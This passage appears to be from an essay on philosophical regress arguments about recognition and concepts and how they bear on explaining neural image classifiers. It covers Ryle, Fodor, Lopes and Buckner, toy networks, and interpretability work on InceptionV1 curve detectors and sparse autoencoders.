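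According to Broad, Price suggested that primary recognition might depend on a trace that past instances of a characteristic leave in a person. On this account, a new instance activates the trace and so feels familiar, even though the person doesn't recall the earlier instances or compare the new one with them. This is only an outline, but it explains one act of recognition without appealing to another. Someone who thinks that recognition has no explanation would have to show that such an explanation is impossible.

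### Responding to a feature without recognising it

The regress depends on treating every use of a feature as an act of recognition. Some cases suggest that people can respond to a feature without recognising it. People's pupils narrow in bright light, but this narrowing is not an act of recognition. The people in Lazarus and McCleary's experiment responded to certain nonsense syllables without recognising them as the ones that came before a shock.

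Someone might reply that they did recognise the syllables, only unconsciously. Whether they did depends partly on how we use the word "recognise", but the regress stops either way. If responding to a feature does not count as recognising it, the regress can stop at the first step. A man can recognise a dog because he responds to its snout, whether or not he recognises the snout.

If responding does count as recognition, the chain is longer but still ends. The man responds to the snout because cells in his visual system respond to edges, and they do so because cells in his retina respond to light. Light changes the shape of a pigment molecule in a retinal cell, which alters the cell's electrical activity. The molecule does not have to respond to some other sign of light first. Either way, some response depends on no earlier recognition, and a scientist can explain how it happens.

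### Fodor's little man and Dennett's shovel

The philosopher Jerry Fodor answered Ryle in *The Appeal to Tacit Knowledge in Psychological Explanation* (1968). Stich and Nichols call the paper perhaps the earliest philosophical account of explaining behaviour by knowledge a person cannot consciously access. Fodor imagined a little man in the head who ties a person's shoes by following a pamphlet of instructions. This seems to lead to the regress, because the little man would need another little man in his head to read the pamphlet.

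Fodor, quoted in Pasanek (2011), answers that the little man only stands in for mental faculties that psychologists cannot yet describe. The explanation lies in the instructions the little man follows. Psychologists can replace him by breaking those instructions into simpler ones until they reach what Fodor calls elementary operations, which the nervous system can perform only as a whole.

Fodor accepted one of Ryle's points. In another passage in Pasanek's collection, he insists that the little man uses the same pamphlet to speak Latin well as to speak it at all. If speaking it well required separate instructions, doing that skilfully would require still more, and the regress would start again.

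Daniel Dennett gave a similar answer in *Brainstorms* (1978). He proposed replacing one clever little man with a team of stupider ones, and each of those with a team of even stupider ones, until the jobs are so simple, such as answering yes or no, that a machine could do them. Tanney quotes his remark that in a computer "a command to dig goes straight to the shovel". Dennett immediately qualifies this, because a lot of switching machinery lies between the command and the shovel. But none of this machinery has to understand the command.

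Tanney objects that this avoids the regress by changing what is being explained. Someone who follows a rule consults and applies it, and can misread or misapply it, whereas a circuit merely behaves in accordance with the rule unless it breaks down. She also argues that a mechanism without a regress is so far only a possibility, and that it would take a separate argument to show that people need one to act rationally or learn a language.

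The objection has some force when the recogniser is a person. Suppose neuroscientists found cells in a chick sexer's brain that respond to convex shapes. This finding might explain why he succeeds, but it would not show whether he knows that he goes by the curve of the bead.

With a neural classifier, the machinery is what we want to explain, and we don't need to suppose that it consults a rule. Tanney asks why a designer would build a machine that consults rules instead of one that simply conforms to them. The bar network conforms to a rule without consulting one. It classifies an image as a plus sign when both bars are complete and no corner is lit, but the sentence stating this rule appears nowhere in the network. A person wrote that sentence to describe what the network does.

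Ryle likewise thought that people exercise skills before theorists work out the rules. Tanney quotes his remark that "There were reasoners before Aristotle and strategists before Clausewitz". An explicit account of recognition can also come after the recognition it describes. It would lead to a regress only if the recogniser had to use the account to recognise anything. This leaves open whether anyone can write such an account for a given network.

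Tanney's objection does point to something that the machinery alone cannot explain. She notes that a penny has the power to buy things, but an anthropologist from Mars who examined one in his laboratory would not find that power in the metal. Similarly, she says, the trainer of a neural network decides which outputs count as right. The bar network's weights explain why an image gets a score above zero, but not why such a score means "plus sign". The same network could recognise the cross on the Swiss flag with no change to any weight. To explain why its outputs are correct, we have to mention the people who chose the labels.

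### From the plus sign down to addition

The bar network is small enough that we can follow the chain of explanations to its end. Suppose its input is the plus sign. Each row of the table after the first explains something that an earlier row relies on.

| What we want to explain | Explanation |
|---|---|
| The verdict is "plus sign" | V and H are 1 and C is 0, so the score is 1 + 1 − 0 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is above zero |
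| V is 1 | Pixels b, e and h are all 1, so their sum is 3, and 3 − 2 = 1 |
| b is 1 | Enough light fell on that part of the camera's sensor to free a certain amount of electric charge |
| The computer adds b and e correctly | A circuit with two input wires switches on its "carry" wire when both inputs are on, which stands for 2 in binary |

The explanation of the verdict mentions bars, and we could say that V recognises a vertical bar. But the explanation of V mentions only pixels and arithmetic. V does not have to recognise that b is lit, because it receives b as a number and adds it to two others. The network performs 15 operations on the nine pixels: 11 to compute V, H and C, three to combine them into a score, and one to check whether the score is above zero. None of these operations requires the computer to recognise anything first.

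The chain is finite in larger networks too, because each layer depends only on earlier ones. AlexNet, the 2012 photograph classifier, has eight layers of adjustable weights, so anyone who traces one of its classifications back through the units it depends on will reach the pixels after eight layers. Some networks feed their output back in as input, but they still run for a limited number of steps before producing a classification.

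A defender of the regress might say that the numbers need interpreting too. *R L Gregory and Others* makes this argument about perception. Richard Gregory and other cognitive theorists held that inner pictures lead to a regress, because something would have to look at them, but that abstract or coded representations do not. The paper replies that every representation, picture or code, needs an interpreter, and that the only way to avoid the regress is to make the whole organism the interpreter.

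This is a good reason not to think of V as a message that the next layer has to read. When V rises from 0 to 1, the score rises by 1, whether or not anyone takes V to stand for a vertical bar. The network can therefore classify an image without anyone interpreting V, but a person who wants an explanation needs to know what V stands for.

Although the regress stops, some of the steps on the way down may have no informative description. We can see this by building a third network for the plus sign, with two units in its middle layer:

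P = ReLU(b + f + 0.3e − a − g + 2)

Q = ReLU(d + h + 0.7e − c − i + 2)

score = P + Q − 8.5

The 2 in each formula keeps the total at zero or above, so ReLU never changes it. P and Q always add up to the tally network's sum plus 4, and the score is the same as the tally network's for every image. For the plus sign, P is 4.3 and Q is 4.7, so the score is 9 − 8.5 = 0.5.

This network also goes from verdict to pixels in two steps. P rises with the top and right arms of the cross and a little with the centre, and it falls with the two left corners. There is no ordinary word for that property, and the formula is about as short as any description of it. The lack of a word does little harm here, because anyone who adds P and Q will find the simple rule of the tally network. A network with millions of weights may or may not have a simple rule hidden in its units in this way, and we can't tell which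 from the fact that its computation ends.

### A second regress, for the reader

Another regress arises for the person who reads the explanation. Suppose a researcher reports that a classifier recognises dogs partly through a unit that responds to "fur texture". A reader learns something from this only if they know what fur looks like. If not, the researcher can describe fur as many thin strands that lie in roughly the same direction, but the reader then has to understand "strand" and "direction". The explanations must eventually use words that the reader understands without further explanation.

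*Grasp and Scientific Understanding* (Strevens, 2024) gives an account of how people can understand such words. Strevens starts from the view that people understand why something happens when they grasp a correct explanation of it, and he asks what grasping involves. Knowing a definition is not enough, since a biology student can memorise the definition of a technical term and still be unable to apply it to a problem. Definitions also rely on other notions, some of which may have no definition.

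Strevens proposes that to grasp a property is to be able to recognise its instances. A person grasps it better the more reliably she can tell instances from non-instances, and the more varied the instances she can recognise. An ordinary dog owner has a good grasp of what dogs are because she can recognise them, even if she has no theory of what makes an animal a dog. That is enough for her to understand an explanation of why dogs have an acute sense of smell.

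On this view, the reader's regress ends in abilities. A reader can grasp "fur" because he can recognise fur, even if he cannot say how. This also replies to the dream theory in the *Theaetetus*, since people can still grasp elements that have no account. But it means that explanations in ordinary words rest on the kind of ability that researchers in this field are trying to explain.

That dependence need not make an explanation circular. An explicit account of how a network recognises dogs has to work for a reader who cannot already recognise dogs, but it can assume that the reader can recognise some other things. "Fur texture" is therefore acceptable as long as the reader can learn to recognise fur without being able to recognise dogs, perhaps from cats and coats. An account that named "dog-like texture" would fail, because the reader would already need to recognise dogs to use it.

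Another weakness of a label like "fur" is that the reader applies it using his own ability to recognise fur, which may not match what the unit does. Suppose the unit also responds to shaggy carpets and dry grass, but hardly at all to a dachshund's smooth coat. A reader who understood the word "fur" perfectly well would then expect the wrong response to all three.

The researcher could instead show him the images that activate the unit most strongly. An example from Strevens suggests why this might not be enough. He invents the word "thrime" for a prime number between 15 and 30. Someone who knows only that the thrimes are 17, 19, 23 and 29 can identify every one of them, yet she seems to have little idea what a thrime is. Infinitely many mathematical properties belong to exactly those four numbers. A gallery of images has the same problem and is also incomplete. The images share many properties,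 and the reader has to guess which ones will decide the unit's response to the next image.

Strevens revised his proposal to deal with such cases. In the revised version, a person grasps a property to the extent that whatever enables her to think about it also enables her to recognise it. The woman with the list thinks about thrimes through the word and recognises them using the list, and the two are almost unrelated. He makes the same point about chick sexers, who grasp what it is to be a male chick through their general concept of maleness. Their skill at sorting chicks plausibly adds little or nothing to that grasp.

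So even a reader who learned to imitate a dog classifier's outputs perfectly might understand little about what makes something a dog. But the question here is how the classifier produces those outputs, so the reader only has to grasp the properties its units respond to.

### Whether a formula needs a reader who can recognise things

A mathematical description seems to avoid both problems with labels. The formula V = ReLU(b + e + h − 2) specifies exactly what V does, including its response to grey pixels, and a reader can apply it without having seen a vertical bar. In a comparable example from Strevens, a child who knows the definition of a prime number and can do arithmetic can check whether a number is prime. The definition gives her a firm grasp of the property because it is also a method for recognising instances.

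Even so, the child has to recognise numerals, and the reader of the formula has to recognise its symbols. Because these include a plus sign, someone who could not recognise plus signs could not read this explanation of how a network recognises them. Replacing the sign with "add" would avoid this problem, but the reader would then have to recognise letters. The reader also has to do the arithmetic, which is a skill, and Ryle's argument gives us reason not to assume that a further set of instructions must lie behind every skill.

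A formula therefore still requires some recognition, but the reader has to read symbols and calculate instead of recognising fur or bars. The reader needs these same abilities whatever the classifier recognises, and they leave far less room for disagreement than "fur texture" does. This is enough for someone who wants an account that does not presuppose the ability to recognise dogs.

A formula can meet Strevens's standard and still be useless as an explanation. He counts an ability even if the person could exercise it only in principle, and speed does not matter. By this standard, a reader with AlexNet's 62 million parameters and unlimited time has a method for recognising whatever any of its units responds to. Strevens also counts abilities that depend on instruments, if the person can operate them without help. So a researcher who can run the network on a new image and read off a unit's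 activation also has a method, even if she has never looked at the weights.

An explanation that tells its reader to run the network presupposes the ability it was supposed to explain, and one that lists all the weights is no shorter than the network. Strevens does not deny this. He describes grasp as only a first step towards understanding, and his theory is about what a reader needs to bring to an explanation, not how informative the explanation itself must be.

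Some descriptions fall between the label and the full list of weights, such as "many thin light and dark lines, side by side and roughly parallel". A reader can picture this, and a programmer can turn it into arithmetic on pixels. Someone can then test the description without relying on anyone's judgement of what looks like fur, by rebuilding the detector by hand from the description and comparing its responses with those of the original. Researchers have done this for units that respond to curves.

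## The argument that similarity cannot explain a concept

Another regress argument is that similarity cannot explain where a concept came from. We might say that a network trained on images of thousands of dogs calls a new animal a dog because it resembles those dogs. But a dachshund resembles a Great Dane in some respects and a ferret in others, and anyone who says which respects matter seems to be using a concept already.

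Philosophers made this argument against the British empiricists long before anyone built a neural network. Whether it also applies to networks depends on whether they form categories as the empiricists described.

### Locke's triangle and what pooling discards

John Locke wrote in 1690 that the general idea of a triangle must be neither equilateral nor scalene, "but all and none of these at once". George Berkeley mocked the idea of a mental picture with contradictory properties. On a kinder reading, Locke meant that the mind leaves out whatever differs between triangles and keeps what they share, but he never explained how it does so. In *Empiricism without Magic* (2018), Buckner argues that convolutional networks, a family of image classifiers that includes AlexNet, provide the missing mechanism.

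A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights, called a filter, at every position in an image. A pooling unit then receives the filter's outputs from several neighbouring positions and passes on only the largest. The unit V from the bar network can serve as a filter. Suppose an image is three pixels high and four wide, and the network applies V to each column. One pooling unit covers columns 1 and 2, and another covers columns 3 and 4.

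| Columns that are fully lit | V at columns 1 to 4 | After pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

The first two images have no lit pixel in common, but pooling gives the same result for both. It discards the exact position of the bar but keeps the information that there is one on the left. The last image has two bars and gives the same result as the first, so pooling also discards the number of bars.

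Larger networks repeat this over several layers, so that later filters work on outputs that already tolerate small shifts. Buckner calls the process "transformational abstraction". On his definition, one format is more abstract than another, for a given range of classification tasks, if it tolerates more of the variation that makes those tasks hard, such as changes in position, size and angle. A chair looks very different from the front and from above, but a good network transforms the two views into similar representations.

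Networks keep some of this variation. Buckner cites Hong and colleagues, who found that properties such as an object's position and size were easiest to recover from the deepest layers. The table shows how some of this information can survive, because the pooled outputs still distinguish left from right. According to Buckner, networks can also reverse the process and draw new chairs from chosen angles, though some need extra layers to fill in what pooling lost.

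Buckner claims only that these networks form categories of their own. He does not claim that they have concepts in the sense associated with the logician Gottlob Frege, which requires agreement between people and objective standards of correctness. He has since written a more ambitious book. According to *Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver* (2025), it argues that suitably configured and trained networks can explain a wide range of human and animal cognitive faculties.

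### Lopes's two arguments

Lopes (2023), in *Can Deep CNNs Avoid Infinite Regress/Circularity in Content Constitution?*, accepts Buckner's comparison but argues that if the networks abstract as the empiricists said people do, they face an objection that Edmund Husserl raised in his *Logical Investigations*. Husserl pointed out that every object belongs to many "circles of similars". A red triangle belongs with the red things and also with the triangles. Something has to distinguish these circles from each other, and Husserl thought a further similarity could not do it. Only a property that is the same in every member, such as redness, would stop the regress.

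Lopes develops the objection with a red triangle, a red square and a green triangle. His regress argument has five steps:

1. The red triangle resembles the red square in one respect (red-likeness) and the green triangle in another (triangle-likeness).
2. Similarity to earlier similarities, among inputs the network has already received, defines the first respect.
3. The second respect gets its definition in the same way.
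4. Those earlier similarities depend for their definition on other earlier similarities.
5. The fourth step applies again without end, so the explanation always assumes the respect that it was supposed to provide.

He also makes a separate charge of circularity, which does not need an endless series:

1. Every concept has an identical content, which is the same each time someone uses it.
2. Empiricists and deep convolutional networks build the contents of concepts out of individuals that are more or less similar.
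3. Similarity presupposes identity.
4. Therefore any explanation of such contents by similarity is circular.

The third premise comes from Husserl and Jerry Fodor. Husserl held that we cannot call two things alike without stating the respect in which they are alike, and that this respect must be the same in both. Fodor added that this dependence of similarity on identity runs only one way, because we can understand identical content without first understanding similar content.

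As evidence that networks work by similarity, Lopes quotes the 2012 paper that introduced AlexNet. The paper treats two images as similar for the network if their 4,096 activations in its last hidden layer are close together. But it uses this measurement to study the network. To classify a new image, AlexNet's last layer multiplies the activations by weights and adds them up, without comparing the image with earlier ones.

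### Red things and triangles in numbers

We can see that the difference matters by giving each of Lopes's three objects two coordinates. The first is colour (1 for red, 0 for green) and the second is shape (1 for a triangle, 0 for a square).

| Object | Coordinates | Score with weights (1, 0) | Score with weights (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red triangle | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Red square | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
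| Green triangle | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |

The red triangle is at a distance of 1 from each of the other two objects, so overall similarity gives no reason to group it with one and not the other. Husserl is right that something else must determine the grouping. In a network, the weights determine it. The weights (1, 0) pick out the red things and (0, 1) pick out the triangles. Neither calculation compares one object with another or requires a name for the respect in which they are alike.

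Lopes could reply that we chose the weights because we already had the concept of red. But a simple training procedure can find them. Let the score be

score = w₁ × colour + w₂ × shape − 0.5

and let a score above zero mean "red". Both weights start at 0.5. If the network wrongly says no, the procedure adds half of each coordinate to the corresponding weight. If it wrongly says yes, the procedure subtracts the same amount.

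The red square scores 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so the network fails to classify it as red, and the correction changes the weights to (1, 0.5). The network now classifies all three objects correctly, but shape still affects the score. The next object is a brown triangle with coordinates (0.3, 1) and the label "not red". It scores 0.3 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.3, so the network wrongly classifies it as red. The procedure subtracts 0.15 from the first weight and 0.5 from the second, which leaves (0.85, 0). Shape no longer affects the score, and the network classifies all four objects correctly.

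The procedure started with arbitrary weights and changed them after two mistakes. At no step did it define the respect in which things are similar by comparing it to earlier similarities. The weights already settle which respect counts, even if someone calls the score a measure of similarity to an ideal red thing, just as the tally network's score measures how well an image matches a plus sign. The second and fourth steps of the regress argument are therefore false as descriptions of how the network comes to sort by colour.

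They might still be true of how the network's output gets a meaning. As with the plus sign and the Swiss flag, the weights do not determine that meaning. The output could mean "red", "neither green nor brown" or "reflects mostly long wavelengths", because all three descriptions fit the four objects. This is a problem for saying what the output means, but it arises because too many descriptions fit, not because each description depends on an earlier one. We can explain why the network put the red square with the red triangle without solving this problem.

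### Whether a yes-or-no answer is enough

The network turns graded scores into all-or-nothing classifications. With the weights (1, 0.5), the red triangle scores 1 and the red square 0.5, but both get the same classification. This sameness looks like the identity that Lopes says a network cannot reach through similarity.

Lopes holds that a concept must work as a unit in reasoning as well as give a repeatable answer. He says this takes what the philosopher W. V. Quine called "the apparatus of identity and quantification". It includes expressions such as "the same", "another" and "all", which let people count things and make claims about every member of a kind. In Quine's view, a young child who lacks this apparatus represents only "half-entities". She may say "red" whenever some red is present, much as an adult says "water", without distinguishing one red thing from two.

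Many classifiers may give the same answer, "dog", for one dog as for three, just as the pooling units gave the same output for one bar as for two. The answer also doesn't show whether this is the dog from yesterday's photograph. Lopes quotes Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, who similarly argue that a network can learn to recognise pictures of the baseball player Derek Jeter without having any idea of Jeter as an individual human being.

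A yes-or-no output does not amount to a concept in Lopes's sense, which requires the ability to count things, keep track of individuals and combine concepts in thoughts. A thermostat has a yes-or-no output too, and a network might lack all three abilities even if it could pick out red things with perfect precision. Some networks have part of what Lopes asks for. Buckner shows the output of one that draws a separate box around each chair in a photograph, which is enough for counting the chairs, though not for reasoning about all chairs.

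### Networks without pooling

If the argument depended on pooling, it would not apply to many networks. The bar network has no pooling units, and Buckner notes that researchers disagree about whether image classifiers need max pooling, which passes on the largest of its inputs. Vision transformers, a more recent family of image classifiers, divide an image into patches and compute each patch's activations using those of the other patches. They can do this without max pooling.

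Lopes (2023) defends a broader version in *Naturalization without associationist reduction*, a reply to the cognitive scientist Jeff Yoshimi. Yoshimi had responded to an earlier paper by Lopes in *Pluralist neurophenomenology*. According to Lopes, he objected that the argument did not generalise beyond simple networks in which signals travel in one direction. Lopes answers that the layout of a network is irrelevant. He argues that a system either has symbols whose content is built in or must get its content from experience, which it can do only by finding similarities and ignoring differences. This would cover vision transformers and any other network that learns from data.

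The argument's weak point is its last step. The network that picks out red things learned from experience by correcting errors, without comparing objects with one another. Lopes can call this learning by similarity if he counts every way of generalising from past data as similarity. But then similarity no longer obviously presupposes a respect that someone has already identified. That premise, plausible for a person judging that two things are alike, is much less plausible for a procedure that adds 0.5 to a weight.

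The broader argument also applies to people, since they too learn from experience. Lopes accepts this and infers that human minds need symbols whose content does not come from experience. In the later *Cognitive Science, Phenomenology, and the Unity of Science* (2024), he still groups neural networks with association by similarity and contrasts them with phenomena that depend irreducibly on syntax.

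### Whether two people need exactly the same concept

The charge of circularity also assumes that different people's concepts of the same thing must have identical content. Fodor's reason was that people share concepts. If Ann and Ben both believe wolves are dangerous, they seem to believe the same thing, which would not be strictly true if Ann's concept of a wolf were only similar to Ben's.

Paul Churchland, a philosopher who drew on neural networks, thought that similarity was enough to explain a concept. He held that a concept's content depends on its position in a space whose dimensions are the activities of neurons or units, and that concepts with nearby positions have similar contents. Fodor and Ernie Lepore objected in 1992 that this assumes we can already tell which dimensions are the same. Ann's brain and Ben's do not have the same neurons, so we cannot compare positions in their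 two spaces until we know which dimensions correspond.

Fodor and Lepore continued the dispute in *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (1999), arguing that even a good measure of similar content could not replace identical content. Nixon comatose on his deathbed would be similar to Nixon dead, but "Nixon is dead" would still be false. People who want a diamond will not settle for even a very good imitation. A large part of the mind's function is to distinguish a landscape that contains a hungry tiger from one that does not, though the two may look very much alike.

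These examples count against a theory that uses overall similarity. They are less effective against a network, which can give heavy weight to the few pixels that show the tiger's stripes and almost none to the rest of the landscape. Two scenes with nearly the same pixels can then get very different scores.

Fodor and Lepore's argument about combining concepts is harder to answer. "Brown" makes the same contribution to "brown dog" as to "brown cat", which is how people can understand combinations they have never met. Similarity does not carry over in this way. In their example, "cat" is close in meaning to "leopard" in "the leopard is on the mat", since both animals are felines. The leopard is similar to the explosion in "the explosion caused a lot of damage", since both are dangerous. But "cat" is not close in meaning to anything in the sentence about the explosion, because the respect in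 which things are compared has changed from being a feline to being dangerous. Using the same weights throughout a single network prevents this change, but it also gives Fodor and Lepore the fixed respect they were asking for. It does not help with comparisons between two networks, whose weights may differ completely.

In 1998 Churchland answered the challenge about different brains with a measure that Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell had developed. It compares distances within each network, so it doesn't require matching one network's units with the other's. The researcher gives both networks the same inputs and records the activations. Within each network, she calculates the distance between the activations for every pair of inputs, then checks how well the two lists of distances correlate.

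Suppose one network represents the red triangle, the red square and the green triangle at (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), as before. Another network has three units and represents them at (0, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2). The distances are 1, 1 and about 1.41 in the first network, and 2, 2 and about 2.83 in the second. The second set of distances is double the first, so the correlation between them is 1, even though the networks have different numbers of units. Laakso and Cottrell found that real networks trained on the same classification task also developed similar patterns of distances, even when they had different numbers of hidden units and different input encodings.

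This is a good answer to the objection that comparison requires matching dimensions, but it does not establish that two networks have the same concept. If two copies of the first network have different final weights, (1, 0) and (0, 1), their internal distances are identical, yet one copy picks out red things and the other picks out triangles. The measure shows how the networks arrange their inputs, but not which part of the arrangement their classifications depend on.

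Researchers still face this difficulty with later methods. *Representational Similarity Analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) introduced a method of the same family for relating brain activity to computational models. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that its use has led to contradictory findings about how closely networks resemble primate vision, possibly because researchers have drawn mistaken conclusions about mechanisms from similarity scores. Townsend (2023) extended Laakso and Cottrell's method to test Churchland's theory of content against its rivals. There are now many competing measures, and what it means for two neural systems to be alike is still an open question, according to The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*.

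Lopes concedes that someone could reject the demand for identical content. On that view, the success of convolutional networks would be evidence that Husserl, Quine and Fodor asked for too much. He prefers to keep the demand, because people use concepts in logical reasoning and because researchers such as Yoshua Bengio agree that deep learning must eventually explain how concepts combine.

### If Lopes is right

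Lopes accepts that convolutional networks classify images accurately, and says they regularly outperform people on various tasks. But he denies that they have the concepts in question or that they recognise objects as members of a kind in the full sense. He thinks they have "similarity amalgams" instead, which are dog-like or cat-like without being the concept DOG or CAT.

Lopes's remedy is a second system, a language of thought made of discrete symbols that can combine in logical reasoning. A statistical system like a convolutional network would learn from examples until its activity settled into a stable pattern for cats. That pattern would then trigger the symbol CAT. Lopes calls this step "brute-causal", meaning that the pattern triggers the symbol without being a reason for it.

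Lopes proposes that experience with cat-like things "locks" the symbol onto cats, by way of the statistical system. If this kind of causal connection can help give the symbol its content, it is unclear why a similar connection could not help make a classifier's output about cats. The symbol's clearest advantage over that output is that a mind can then use it in thoughts such as "no cat is a dog".

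In Lopes's own account, the statistical system tells cats from dogs, and the symbol becomes active only afterwards. Explaining how a classifier tells them apart would therefore mean explaining the statistical system, and nothing in his argument implies that nobody could write such an explanation. It could mention fur and whiskers even if the network has no concept of either, because the reader has those concepts.

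The argument does give researchers a reason to be careful with such words. After its first correction, the network in the colour example classified the red triangle, the red square and the green triangle correctly, and "it detects red" would have seemed a good account. But the network would have called the brown triangle red and a square of the same brown not red. The slightly longer description "colour counts twice as much as shape", together with the threshold, would have predicted both answers.

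## How far named features explain real image classifiers

To explain a real image classifier explicitly, researchers usually start with a single unit. They find out what activates it, name it, and read from the weights how the network computes its activation from earlier units. Then they change the unit to see whether the classification changes.

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) applied this method to InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They claimed that most features in such networks are understandable, that the connections between features are too, and that similar features form in different networks. They called all three claims speculative. Many researchers doubted the first, partly because a unit that seems to detect an object may only detect a texture that usually goes with it.

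### Naming a unit and reading its weights

The simplest way to find out what activates a unit is to run the network on many photographs and look at the ones that activate it most. But those photographs may have several things in common. In the 2020 talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah gives the example of a unit that seems to respond to dogs' heads but might instead respond to snouts, or to a kind of fur found only on heads.

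Feature visualisation can help decide between these possibilities. Researchers start with random pixels and repeatedly change them to raise the unit's activation, so everything in the finished picture is there because it raised the activation. For this unit, the picture showed a snout, eyes and fur arranged roughly as on a head, which supports the name "dog head detector".

Once the units in one layer have names, people can read the weights that connect them to the next layer. In a middle layer of InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found a unit that responds to cars. It is active when window detectors respond near the top of the area it covers and wheel detectors respond near the bottom. A simplified version with invented weights would be:

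car = ReLU(windows in the upper half + wheels in the lower half − 1)

If each input is 1 when the part is present and 0 when it is absent, the unit is active only when there are windows above wheels. This description is explicit and informative, because someone who had never seen a car could apply it if they could recognise windows and wheels. But the simplified formula would also accept a bus, so it cannot fully explain how a network tells cars from other vehicles.

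The team also traced a circuit, their word for a set of connected features, that detects dogs' heads. One pathway responds to heads facing left and another to heads facing right, and each lowers the activity of the other. Later units respond to heads facing either way. If this description is right, removing part of one pathway should mainly affect how the network classifies animals facing one way. Olah reports that when the team removed a detector for right-facing heads and necks, the network misclassified animals facing right. This result shows that the classification depends on the detector, which the photographs and the feature visualisation could not show.

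The team understood about 3,000 of the roughly 10,000 units in InceptionV1 "quite well". They had covered around 80% of the early layers, and most of the gaps were in the later layers, which are closest to the final classification. Olah said that nobody yet understood any non-trivial neural network.

### Curve detectors rebuilt by hand

The team's most thorough work was on ten units in an early layer, each responding to curves at a particular angle. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) first tested whether "curve" was the right name. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly each one activated the unit under study. The images that strongly activated the unit were reliably curves at the expected angle.

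However, the unit is active in only about 11% of cases, and usually weakly. Many of the images that activated it weakly did not look like curves to Cammarata. To judge how much these cases matter, the researchers multiplied each level of activation by how often it occurs, so that ten images with an activation of 10 count as much as one image with an activation of 100. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's activity.

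The researchers attributed the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that activate the unit by mistake. Visualisations provided some evidence for this by revealing faint curves that Cammarata had missed in many of the images. But if the unit responds to curves too faint for a careful person to see, someone who knows only the word "curve" cannot reliably predict its response by looking at an image.

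The researchers also drew curves by computer and varied their angle and radius. The best drawings raised activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average. But barely visible changes to a drawing could alter activation by several standard deviations, which a reader would not expect from the word "curve".

A stricter test is to build a curve detector from the description alone, as Cammarata, Goh and colleagues did in *Curve Circuits* (2021). According to Rohin Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter, one of them set the weights without looking at the original network. The rebuilt network had around 50,000 parameters, and Olah says a small computer program filled in its weights.

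Edge detectors feed into detectors for rough lines, which feed into detectors for clearer lines and simple curves, and those feed into the final curve detectors. Each final detector has positive weights from the simple-curve detectors that lie along its arc and match its direction at that point, and negative weights from those that curve the opposite way. Rotating this arrangement gives the detectors for the other angles, and Shah estimates that this symmetry reduces the amount to explain about fiftyfold.

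Rebuilding is a strong test of whether an account is explicit, because a program can't fill gaps in the description by knowing what a curve looks like, as a human reader can. If the description had left out an essential step, the rebuilt units would not have worked, but their responses to drawn curves were close to those of the original units over a range of radii and angles.

Shah notes that the rebuilt detectors, unlike the originals, could not handle different colours and textures, so the description leaves out whatever makes that possible. The rebuilt detectors' success also doesn't prove that InceptionV1 uses the same method, just as the bar network's success at recognising plus signs doesn't show how the tally network recognises them. The evidence that InceptionV1 does use it comes from the original weights. Olah and colleagues could read the same method in them and saw no sign of a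 second one, but they did not understand what many of the smaller weights do.

This account is explicit, far shorter than a list of 50,000 weights, and faithful in outline. It is still incomplete, even though it covers only ten units. The researchers expected to understand these units in a week, but they spent months on them and concluded that a complete investigation would take a book.

### Units that respond to several things

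Many units don't have one clear meaning. Researchers call them polysemantic. Olah and colleagues describe a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Feature visualisation produced whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things, which suggests that the unit isn't detecting some subtle property they share, such as a pair of round shiny shapes.

The car detector suggests how polysemantic units arise. In the next layer, the network spreads the information about cars over several units that mainly respond to dogs, rather than keeping a separate unit for cars. This is superposition in a real network, and it does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

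Superposition makes weights much harder to interpret. If two connected units each have five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections between meanings. For example, a positive weight from a unit that responds to cat faces and car fronts to a unit that responds to dogs and cars might help the network detect cars, but it might also have the unwanted side effect of letting cat faces activate the second unit.

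Researchers can also choose the wrong name for a unit. One unit in a later layer of InceptionV1 seemed to detect upward-facing curves, but it also responded at two other angles. In photographs, it responded to the tops of cups and pans seen from the side, so "tilted circle" described it better. *Curve Detectors* uses this unit to show that interpreting networks can be subjective.

In other cases, researchers find no feature to name. Shah describes work on CLIP, an OpenAI network that learned to match images with their captions. CLIP could often identify a photograph as coming from San Francisco, and could sometimes identify the part of the city. The researchers found no unit for San Francisco, and no sign that the network combined "California" with "city".

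A network can represent a feature without having a single unit for it. The ten curve detectors leave two large gaps in the range of angles they cover. *Curve Detectors* suggests that units responding to two angles at once help to fill these gaps. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) uses a sparse autoencoder and reports additional curve features whose preferred angles fall in gaps between the known units. These features correspond to directions in a layer's activity.

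### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

Let a be a layer's list of activations. A sparse autoencoder, which is a separate network, turns it into a longer list f of feature activations, most of them zero, and then tries to recover a from f:

f = ReLU(E·a + b)

â = D·f + c

E and D are tables of weights, and b and c are lists of constants. The autoencoder learns all of them. Each column of D is one feature's direction, and â is the reconstruction of the original activity. Training adjusts the weights and constants to reduce a loss, commonly of this form:

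loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ·(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term sums the squared differences between the original activity and the reconstruction. The second penalises active features, so that only a few are active at once, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Training must also limit the length of each direction, since otherwise making the directions longer and the activations smaller could reduce the penalty.

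The penalty usually makes the reconstruction slightly wrong. Suppose one feature with an activation of 1 would reproduce the activity exactly, and λ is 0.2. An activation of 1 gives no error and a penalty of 0.2. An activation of 0.9 gives an error of 0.01 and a penalty of 0.18, for a lower total of 0.19. Training therefore settles on 0.9.

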